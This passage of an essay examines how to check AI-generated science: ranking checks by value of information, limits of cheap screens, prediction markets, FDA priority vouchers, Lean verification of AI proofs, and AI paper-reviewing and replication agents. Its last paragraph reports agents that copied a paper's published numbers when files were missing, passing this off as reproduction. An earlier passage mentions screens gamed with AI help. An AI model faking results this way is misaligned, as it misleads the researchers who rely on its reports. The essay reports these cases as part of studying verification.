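The pesticide is missing from the third order because nobody would release it even if it passed. Passing would raise the chance that it is good from 10 to 78 per cent, but it could do so much harm that people should be 83 per cent sure it is good before releasing it. Ten weeks of checking would therefore not change the decision. The same is true of a candidate so promising that people would release it even if it failed.

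After 25 weeks, a team that ranked by value per week of checking would have finished checking the sensor and the drug, worth 45.6 units together. Checking in order of arrival would have produced 42.4 units, and starting with the highest expected benefit would have produced 38.1. A team that started with the greatest potential harm would have finished checking only the pesticide and gained nothing. The length of each check matters because checking the sensor first delays the drug by two weeks, while checking the drug first delays the sensor by 20.

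Checking the most dangerous candidate first makes much more sense if candidates go on sale unless somebody finds a reason to stop them, as new chemicals could in the United States before 2016. If the pesticide were allowed on sale by default in this way, checking it would be worth about 87 units a week, far more than checking anything else in the queue.

First come, first served needs no estimates, and officials can't easily bend it to help a friend. But it gives the most attention to whoever submits the most, which is why arXiv and the NIH have capped submissions. Ranking by value of information needs estimates of each candidate's chance of being good, its benefit and its harm, and the people who know most about a candidate usually want it approved. If the drug's real chance of being good were 10 per cent instead of 50, its check would be worth 0.2 units a week, and it should come after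 the adhesive.

### Screening many to check a few

Nobody can estimate all this carefully for 10,000 candidates, so most triage starts with a cheap screen. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much such a screen can help. The model uses four quantities:

- *K* is the number of candidates that go through the screen.
- *B* is the number that then get an expensive check (not the benefit, as in the previous section).
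- *p* is the base rate, here the share of candidates that would repay a check.
- *J* is the quality of the screen, measured as the average information, in bits, that a candidate's score gives about whether it would repay a check.

The hit rate, meaning the share of checks that pay off, can be no higher than:

*p* + *c*√(*JK*/*B*)

where *c* is at most √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59.

Suppose one candidate in 100 is worth checking, and a laboratory screens 10,000 candidates and checks 100. A perfect screen would provide about 0.08 bits of information per candidate, but suppose this one provides only 0.0001, about 800 times less. Then *JK*/*B* is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the hit rate is at most 0.01 + 0.059. Up to about seven of the 100 candidates checked could be worth checking, compared with an average of one if the laboratory picked at random.

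The square root arises because the number of bits needed to shift a probability grows with the square of the shift. The screen yields *JK* bits in total, so the *B* chosen candidates can have at most *JK*/*B* bits each. By Pinsker's inequality, shifting a probability by *d* takes at least 2*d*²/ln 2 bits. Setting this minimum equal to *JK*/*B* and solving for *d* gives the second term of the formula.

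The limit of seven hits in 100 can't be reached in this example, because Pinsker's inequality is loose when good candidates are rare. An exact calculation with the same *J* gives at most 2.4 hits in 100, and if the scores follow a bell curve, You's more detailed formula gives only about 1.3. To get seven, the laboratory would need a screen about 12 times as informative, with nearly all of the information in its top scores. The general point still holds, because even that screen would be weak, with about a seventieth of the information in a perfect one.

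Screening more candidates helps a laboratory most when a few of them get extreme scores. If scores follow a bell curve, raising the number screened (*K*) from 10,000 to a million lifts the hit rate only from about 1.3 to 1.5 in 100. If the top scores follow a power law, so that a few candidates score far above the rest, the same increase could roughly triple the gain from screening. A laboratory can find out which case applies by doubling the number it screens. If the top few scores hardly improve, its money is better spent on something else.

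The model also assumes that nobody is gaming the screen. In the example, 9,900 of the 10,000 candidates would not be worth checking. If the makers of one in 100 of those learned how to get a top score, their 99 candidates would take nearly all the checks. This assumption seems to me the more serious limit for papers and grant applications, where authors can use AI to polish whatever the screen measures. A program that designs molecules to score well can have the same effect.

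### Betting on what will hold up

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to improve screening. One is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a later experiment confirms a claim. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance of confirmation at about 30 per cent. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets for science in the 1990s. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI agents could do the trading, because human traders are few, biased and slow. If the markets proved reliable, they could sort millions of untested hypotheses. *The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining markets with statistical thresholds and software that looks for anomalies.

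Prediction markets with human traders have a decent but unspectacular record. In 2015 Dreber and colleagues ran markets on 41 psychology studies that other researchers were repeating, and the prices predicted the right result 71 per cent of the time. But only 36 per cent of the studies in the wider project held up, a figure Mo (2026) also cites in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*. Someone who always bet on failure would therefore have been right nearly two thirds of the time.

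A market also depends on the tests it is meant to ration, because a contract can't pay out until somebody runs the experiment. If a laboratory tests only the hypotheses with the highest prices, a trader who spots an underrated one earns nothing unless its price rises enough for the laboratory to test it. The laboratory could fix this by also testing a few hypotheses at random, whatever their price. If the traders are AIs, a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. And a price estimates only the chance that a claim is true. A hypothesis trading at 97 cents may not need a test, while one at 40 cents may need one urgently if a large trial depends on that hypothesis.

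### A public status for each claim

Triage works better when people know what others have already checked. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a shared layer that collects these checks. In its hypothetical example, one researcher checks a paper's key lemma, another runs the code, and a reading group finds an unfair comparison. Their findings stay in private notes, referees' reports and social media posts, so the next reader has to start again.

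*The Verification Bottleneck* would give each claim a public status that depends on how deeply people have checked it. Mo describes three tiers of checking. Software checks everything for consistency and basic statistical errors, people inspect a random sample and anything the software flags, and experts fully review the highest-stakes claims. AI agents with a good record in a field would get lighter checks there.

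Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that an untested idea does little harm until another claim or a decision depends on it. They would therefore map which claims depend on which and have somebody check the important ones before the project passes a "decision gate", such as the start of an experiment. An accountable person could let the project through with some claims unchecked, but would have to accept the risk openly. This applies the idea of value of information, because the team checks whatever could change its next decision.

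OpenAI has already tried something like public statuses. It released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts recorded at different stages of verification, and later revised or withdrew some of them. Labels let readers treat the manuscripts with suitable caution, but they don't add checkers. Someone has to keep the labels up to date, and most claims would probably stay at the lowest level. Readers might also take "passed automated checks" to mean "true". The label would be safer if it said what the check was, who did it and what it didn't cover.

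Checking agents less because they have a good record requires more care, since a record is good evidence only about similar work. Somebody has to notice when the work changes, which the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX's software.

### Auditing what the screen rejected

Checking a random sample of all candidates lets a laboratory estimate how many good ones its screen misses. If it checks only the 100 highest-scoring candidates out of 10,000, it learns how many of those are bad, but not how many of the other 9,900 are good. A screen that rejects every unusual idea could then look excellent for years.

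To find out whether its screen rejects good candidates, the laboratory has to pick some of the rejects at random and give them the full check. The NeurIPS experiments did this for peer review by having a second committee judge papers that the first had rejected. Choosing the rejects that look most interesting would work less well, because people would pick the ones that resemble the candidates the screen accepts.

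A small number of audits can expose a bad screen. If a fifth of the rejected candidates were good, 50 random audits would find about ten. Showing that a screen works well takes more audits. If 100 audits find nothing good, the rule of three shows only that the share of good candidates among the rejects is probably below 3 per cent, which could still mean nearly 300 missed discoveries among 9,900 rejects. The laboratory can learn more from the same number of audits by checking one in ten rejects just below the cut-off and one in 100 elsewhere. To correct for the uneven sampling, it should then count each good candidate it finds as ten if it was just below the cut-off and as 100 otherwise.

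Random audits also discourage cheating. If each submission has a 5 per cent chance of an audit that would catch a fraud, cheaters lose on average once the penalty is more than 19 times the gain. Mo points out that AI agents have no careers or reputations to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on whoever runs them.

Audit results can also improve the screen, because they include the kind of failures that the fast model of aircraft wings had never seen. Audits use scarce checks on candidates that are probably bad, but setting aside about a twentieth of the budget for them seems reasonable where a check is a computation or a laboratory test. Medicine is harder, because nobody should give patients a drug that looks useless just to find out whether the screen was right. Audits there have to stop at tests in cells and animals, which poorly predict how a drug will work in people.

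### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, a form of triage that aims to give selected drugs a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a drug must serve at least one of five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering a breakthrough therapy, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States, or making medicines more affordable. Companies can submit parts of their applications early and get more contact with reviewers. A council of senior officials discusses the reviewers' recommendation, but the approval standard is the same as for other drugs.

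McGovern reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers. It had approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have, and rejected one. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

Officials exaggerated the speed. They counted from the day the FDA accepted an application as complete, which can be 60 days after the company sent it. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026) counted from submission, as did Eglovitch (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, whose article supplies the figure for Wegovy:

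| Drug | Days by the FDA's count | Days from submission | What the FDA already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zongertinib (lung cancer) | 44 | 104 | It had approved the drug for other patients in 2025 |
| Tec-Dara (blood cancer) | 55 | 90 | It had approved both ingredients for the same cancer |
| Orforglipron (obesity) | 50 | 71 | Similar drugs had been in use for two decades |
| Higher-dose Wegovy (obesity) | Not given | 54 | It had approved a lower dose |

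These decisions were still quick compared with zongertinib's first approval, which took 235 days. But the last column suggests that much of the speed came from choosing applications that were easy to review. Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard, told FactCheck.org that comparing such cases with the average new drug was like "comparing apples and gorillas". The FDA had also approved some cancer drugs in under 80 days long before the vouchers existed.

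Complaints of favouritism are hard to settle, mainly because the FDA explained so little. CSPI's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a submission from a consumer group that wants the programme closed, found that ten of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Affordability was one of the official priorities, so some overlap would be natural. But CSPI found no stated reason for 13 of the awards, and the FDA did not publish its selection guide until it had chosen 18 of the drugs. The FDA also gave vouchers to three psychedelic drugs six days after the president ordered it to prioritise such treatments. This list could have come from either an honest or a corrupt system, which is a good reason to publish the criteria and the reasons before awarding vouchers.

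Public Citizen objects in *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) that where a company makes a drug has no bearing on whether it is safe or effective. That is a decisive objection to changing the standard for approval, but a weaker one to changing the order in which drugs are reviewed. A cheap drug reaches more patients than an expensive one, and a domestic antibiotic factory might prevent a shortage, so both can add to the benefit of an early decision. But officials can stretch benefits like these to cover almost any company they want to help. The economist David Ridley says in BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security* that the programme "requires the government to pick winners", though he adds that this is normal for research grants.

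The vouchers also took reviewers away from other drugs. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin, the drug for the blood disorder porphyria that the agency turned down, and then asked for more time. Nobody seems to have measured how long the division's other applications waited, so the programme's net effect on patients is unknown. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, saw some merit in the programme but called the one-to-two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. Reviewers resisted the target in some cases, and two experts told Reuters that delays to several of the drugs were reassuring.

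The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Commissioner Makary left in May 2026. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. McGovern writes that career scientists now set the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. If the FDA tries again, it could publish a list of eligible drugs and award the vouchers by lottery. That would make favouritism much harder, and comparing the drugs that won with those that lost would show what effect a voucher has.

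### Who waits when money or speed sets the order

An older kind of FDA voucher leaves the choice to the market. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease has received a voucher that gives another drug a six-month review deadline instead of a ten-month one. The company can use the voucher or sell it. Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026) found in *Priority without progress* that vouchers sold for $60 million to $290 million and that almost all the known buyers were large companies.

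Four months is a third of a year, so at $100 million a voucher pays for itself only if the drug will earn profits of more than about $300 million a year. A drug for a rare disease, or for people who can't afford much, will seldom earn that much, however many years of life it would save. Officials don't have to choose which drugs to review sooner, because the price of the voucher determines it. According to CSPI, FDA officials told congressional auditors in 2016 that a similar voucher, for rare children's diseases, interfered with their ability to set priorities by public health need.

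Selling a voucher may sometimes pay for work on diseases that companies would otherwise ignore, as defenders argue. Bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that earned a voucher, has since reached patients in more than 150 countries. But many of the drugs that earned vouchers were old. Miltefosine, which treats the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, had been approved in India for 12 years when its owner, Knight Therapeutics, won a voucher and sold it for $125 million. Goh and colleagues report frequent shortages of the drug in recent years. They want future vouchers to depend on fair prices and on registering the drug in the countries that need it.

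If treatments are ranked by ease of testing, an agency that wants to announce fast approvals will favour new doses and wider uses of familiar drugs, and patients whose disease needs an entirely new treatment will wait. Any such ranking also disadvantages diseases that need long trials, such as osteoporosis, and research that nobody can check with a quick computation.

Even ranking by value per week can leave a candidate waiting forever. In the queue above, the sensor went ahead of the drug because it took two weeks to check, which was the right choice for one sensor. If an equally good sensor arrived every two weeks, the drug would never reach the front, although checking it is worth five times as much as checking any one sensor. The team would still produce the most benefit per week, but the patients who need the drug would get none of it. To prevent this, the team could reserve some reviewers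 for slow checks, or move a candidate up the queue the longer it waits. With half its time reserved, it would finish the drug in 40 weeks and check ten fewer sensors, giving up 75 units of value to gain 38. Whether that is fair to the people who would have used the sensors depends on whose benefit should count for more, which the team can't settle by arithmetic.

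## Machine-checked proof and what it leaves to people

A queue of unchecked results matters much less when each check takes almost no time or effort. Mathematics has come closest to this, because a computer can check a proof without understanding its subject.

### How a proof assistant works

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined proofs precisely enough for a machine to check them. In his definition, which Nesterov (2026) gives in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a list of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking a statement takes no insight, only a search for the axiom or the two earlier statements.

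Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, uses a different logical system but works on the same principle. A person or an AI system writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Mistakes elsewhere in the software do little harm, because they produce steps that the kernel rejects. The word "sorry" can stand in for a missing part of a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows this with a proof that 2 = 2. Anyone who relies on a proof has to check that no "sorry" remains.

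Proofs can also cite results from Mathlib, a shared library that human experts review. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code. Human review matters most for the definitions, because the kernel cannot check whether a definition captures what mathematicians mean.

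### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a plausible attempt to write this formally: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and its negation has a very short proof. Lean's kernel would rightly accept that proof, and somebody could announce a machine-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

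A mistake in writing a statement can also make it too easy to prove. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. One careless condition can make a hard conjecture trivially true in the same way.

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI model a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned Lean code that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the code, which verified the theorem but not the written proof.

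Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. One lemma in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves slightly less. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Readers can rely on Lean if they only want the main theorem, but they have to check the written argument if they want to reuse the lemma.

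### Automatic formalisation

People used to translate proofs into formal language by hand. For the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, this took about 20 person-years, according to Hales. Hardly anyone would put that much work into formalising an ordinary paper.

AI systems now translate proofs into machine-checkable form. In September 2026 Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. By November the company could do the same job in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but authors and referees had missed them.

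Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do this for their own papers. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that mathematicians have begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, claiming theorems before they write them up readably. One mathematician held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

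Automatic formalisation has removed most of the labour from checking a proof, but someone still needs a computer that can run the check. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on the Fermat code, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Someone also has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. That work does not grow with the length of the proof, but it can be considerable. About 5,600 lines of definitions matter for the classification of finite simple groups, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof of the statement is the best evidence that the statement is right. If the list of groups left one out, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it, but a definition that was too broad could still pass.

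Earlier attempts went badly. The formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that Meta published in May 2026 were full of errors. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the technology but warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage. For example, thousands of later proofs might depend on a flawed definition in a shared library.

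### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in 11. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and his colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

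Reading the manuscripts takes far longer. If they averaged 50 pages and an expert could check five pages a day, one person would need about 30 years. A hundred experts could do it in four months, but each paper has few qualified readers, and several papers may need the same ones. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the list included almost all the major open problems in the field. The papers also depend on one another. A 62-page paper about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

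By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. On 12 November Buzzard also counted three withdrawals, all because of a sign error. None of the three papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalisation keeps errors out, because three papers picked at random would all have lacked a complete Lean proof about one time in five.

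Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the manuscripts came with a complete Lean proof. In a later count, Xena found that about 45 per cent had some Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

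OpenAI did not have outsiders confirm before the release that the formal statements matched the original problems. Nobody had done so four days later, and by mid-November nobody had done so systematically, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. This check is easy for some of the most important results. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. For papers like this, people have a much smaller backlog because they need to read only the statements, not the proofs. The manuscripts without Lean proofs still need either a full reading or formalisation.

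### How people checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The position of the zeros governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It also covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he published 17 million lines of Lean and no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading those at five pages per working day would take one person more than 200 years.

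The next day, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof. They answered four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the original problem? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
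| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

The formal statement is short. If *s* is a zero of the zeta function and is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before this proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to fit it.

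Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It records that one checker took 28 minutes and another took just over three. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. A newer version of one of them accepted the proof.

People wanted several checkers because AI had become good at finding bugs in them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that an independent checker called nanoda missed the error too. The two programs had similar weaknesses, so the second added little. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a different remedy, a checker formally proven never to accept a false theorem, assuming only that ordinary set theory is sound.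 Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Proof as a social process

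In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes mathematical knowledge only after people have read it, criticised it and used it. DeMillo and Lipton think the October release confirms this, and they call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They think OpenAI expects mathematicians to spend their scarce attention sorting its output for free.

They count 162 machine-checked papers in the release, fewer than Buzzard does, and object even to those. The formal definitions may not capture the original problem. The check depends on layers of software that may have bugs. And people learn nothing from a proof they can't read except that the theorem is true.

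The history of Euler's formula for solids supports their point about definitions. Euler found that a solid's number of corners, minus its number of edges, plus its number of faces, is 2. This works for a cube (8 − 12 + 6) but gives 0 for a picture frame. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula covers, and a proof assistant would not have settled that for them.

Their case against the software is weaker. A checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, which contradicts their claim that a mathematician must also trust the AI model that produced the argument. They also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but within days Lean and several other checkers had accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

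The complaint about unreadable proofs is harder to answer, though it does not fit all of the October papers. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a trick of his, and he called the solutions deeply creative. He evidently learned something from them. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

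Even if mathematicians have no duty to read a proof, as DeMillo and Lipton say, an unread proof can do harm by removing the incentive to find a better one. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes announcing his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never writing down the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would write it, but by claiming the result he had taken away the reward for doing so. Machine proofs could have that effect on hundreds of problems at once. Henry Wilton, another mathematician who reacted to the release, points out that open problems also gave the field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

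These losses are real and affect future understanding as well as mathematicians' careers, but they are not reasons to doubt the theorems. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain it and take questions. That is a fair thing to ask in return for mathematicians' attention, but a poor test of correctness, since nobody can check 199 pages during a talk. Mathematicians can also still decide which mathematics is worth doing, as Braverman (2026) urges them to in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

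### Correct and understood

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) proposes labelling findings as "verified" or "understood". People could use a verified finding while others worked on explaining it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people are less able to foresee or correct failures when they rely on findings they don't understand.

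Whether someone needs to understand a result depends on what they want to do with it. If the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a programmer can determine for certain whether a large number is prime by running a known number of trials, and only needs to know that the hypothesis is true. (The practical gain is small, because a 1,024-bit number would need about a million trials, while the usual random test comes very close to certainty after a few dozen.) A mathematician who hopes to extend a proof of the hypothesis to other functions has to know how the proof works.

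Relying on a result that nobody understands is safer in mathematics than in medicine, because a theorem lists the conditions under which it holds. A successful drug trial doesn't provide such a list, so a doctor whose patient is pregnant, or takes another medicine that the trial excluded, has to reason from how the drug works or wait for more data. Understanding also helps when a drug damages some patients' livers, because chemists can design a safer version much more easily if they know why.

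### How far the method carries over

The method suits software well because a program is already written in a formal language. Lean's website shows a search program with a proof that any number it reports missing from a sorted list really is missing. But people still have to specify what they want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The 737 MAX's MCAS software could also have been proved to meet its specification, because the fatal mistakes were in the design and in Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

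Cryptography is a more mixed case. A proof can show that a program carries out an encryption method correctly, or that breaking the method would require solving a certain mathematical problem. Users still have to assume that the problem is hard for typical keys. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that even approximate solutions to a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to find. Related problems underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. But the proof is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't show how hard typical ones are. A proof about the mathematics also doesn't stop a thief from working out the key by measuring how much power a chip uses.

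*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) tried the method on science outside mathematics. An AI agent proposed a mathematical model and its assumptions, a researcher approved or rejected them, and Lean checked everything that followed. On four small problems, such as how fast a cup of coffee cools, the final proofs ran to as many as 428 lines, and the researcher never had to read more than 97 lines of any one. A valid proof can still give a wrong prediction if an assumption is false, for example if somebody puts a lid on the cup. Medvedev and colleagues add that no amount of data can formally prove a general theory unless one first assumes a model of how the data arise.

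Formal proof is therefore most useful in engineering where people already trust the equations, as they do for the stress in a bracket made of a familiar metal. For a new crystal, it could confirm that a computer had calculated the energy correctly. It would not have revealed the error at A-Lab, whose predictions were probably based on the wrong arrangement of atoms. No equations predict whether a patient with scarred lungs will breathe better after a year on rentosertib, so patients would still have to take the drug in the phase III trial, though Lean could check the trial's statistics.

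## AI systems as reviewers and replicators

Where a proof assistant can't help, AI systems can still do some of the work of human checkers. They are now useful for finding errors in a paper and rerunning its analysis, but much less reliable at judging whether its result matters.

### Finding errors in a paper

*The Verification Bottleneck* puts AI's recall, the share of errors it finds in a manuscript, at 21 per cent. The figure seems to come from SPOT, a 2025 test built from 83 papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Only about 6 per cent of the problems that the best model flagged were known errors, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

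Later systems have done much better. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, describes a checker from late 2025, built on GPT-5, that missed about 40 per cent of real errors. About 17 per cent of its flags were false alarms. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong equation, so its task may have been easier than SPOT's. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible errors per paper from leading AI conferences and journals. At those rates, about 3.9 of the 4.7 would be real, and the checker would have missed another 2.6.

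False alarms can be rarer still when the AI has something concrete to compare the text with. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, set out to compare 100 papers with their authors' code using an AI agent, with a second pass to remove weak findings. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could get. Researchers examined 120 of these and judged two wrong and ten more trivial. This low rate of false alarms is impressive, but a system can achieve it by reporting only the clearest problems, so it doesn't show how many discrepancies the agent missed.

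*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen 2026) quotes *The Economist*'s account of a test by Refine, a company that checks research. Refine ran several leading models on 100 economics papers that the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. The models raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. After a person had looked over the serious ones, one paper in ten had at least one grave error. Most of the issues raised about a typical paper are therefore minor, and its author has to find the few that matter.

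The models of late 2026 can also find mistakes in difficult mathematics. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used leading models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem. The models found a mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions held after the authors made corrections. Nobody knows how many mistakes remain, so recall can't be calculated and compared with the 21 per cent.

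Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, whom Cowen also quotes, is more cautious about economic theory. He found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but "does not yet reliably substitute for the human judgment" needed to find one.

### Rerunning the analysis

Rerunning an analysis tests whether a study's data and methods produce its published numbers, but not whether the data are genuine or the study was well designed. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model over the files that accompany 4,452 economics articles, more than any journal could have paid people to check. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles (78 per cent), counting those in appendices. A discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean that an article's conclusions are wrong.

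The company K-Dense cites a 2026 study in which Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 78 per cent of a set of papers, whereas earlier agents had rarely exceeded 40 per cent on comparable work. Agents reproduce far fewer results when they have to rebuild more of the research. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models 100 machine-learning papers and fixed in advance which result each agent had to reproduce. Human teams show a similar pattern in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), which covers 64 articles from one psychology journal.

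| Who did the work | What they started with | Fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI agent, machine learning | Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Best AI agent, machine learning | Code and data | 27% |
| Best AI agent, machine learning | Public data but no code | 15% |
| Human teams, psychology | Authors' final dataset | 58% |
| Human teams, psychology | Raw data | 28% |

The fields differ too much for this table to show whether people or agents are better. Three of the four models in RECLAIM were also open-weight, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Most failed agents stopped early, after using an average of 29 per cent of their computing budget. Their most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

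An agent asked to reproduce a paper can also cheat by copying its results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions a social science test in which agents that had the paper sometimes returned its numbers when missing files prevented a real reproduction. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by giving agents only the original data and a description of the methods.

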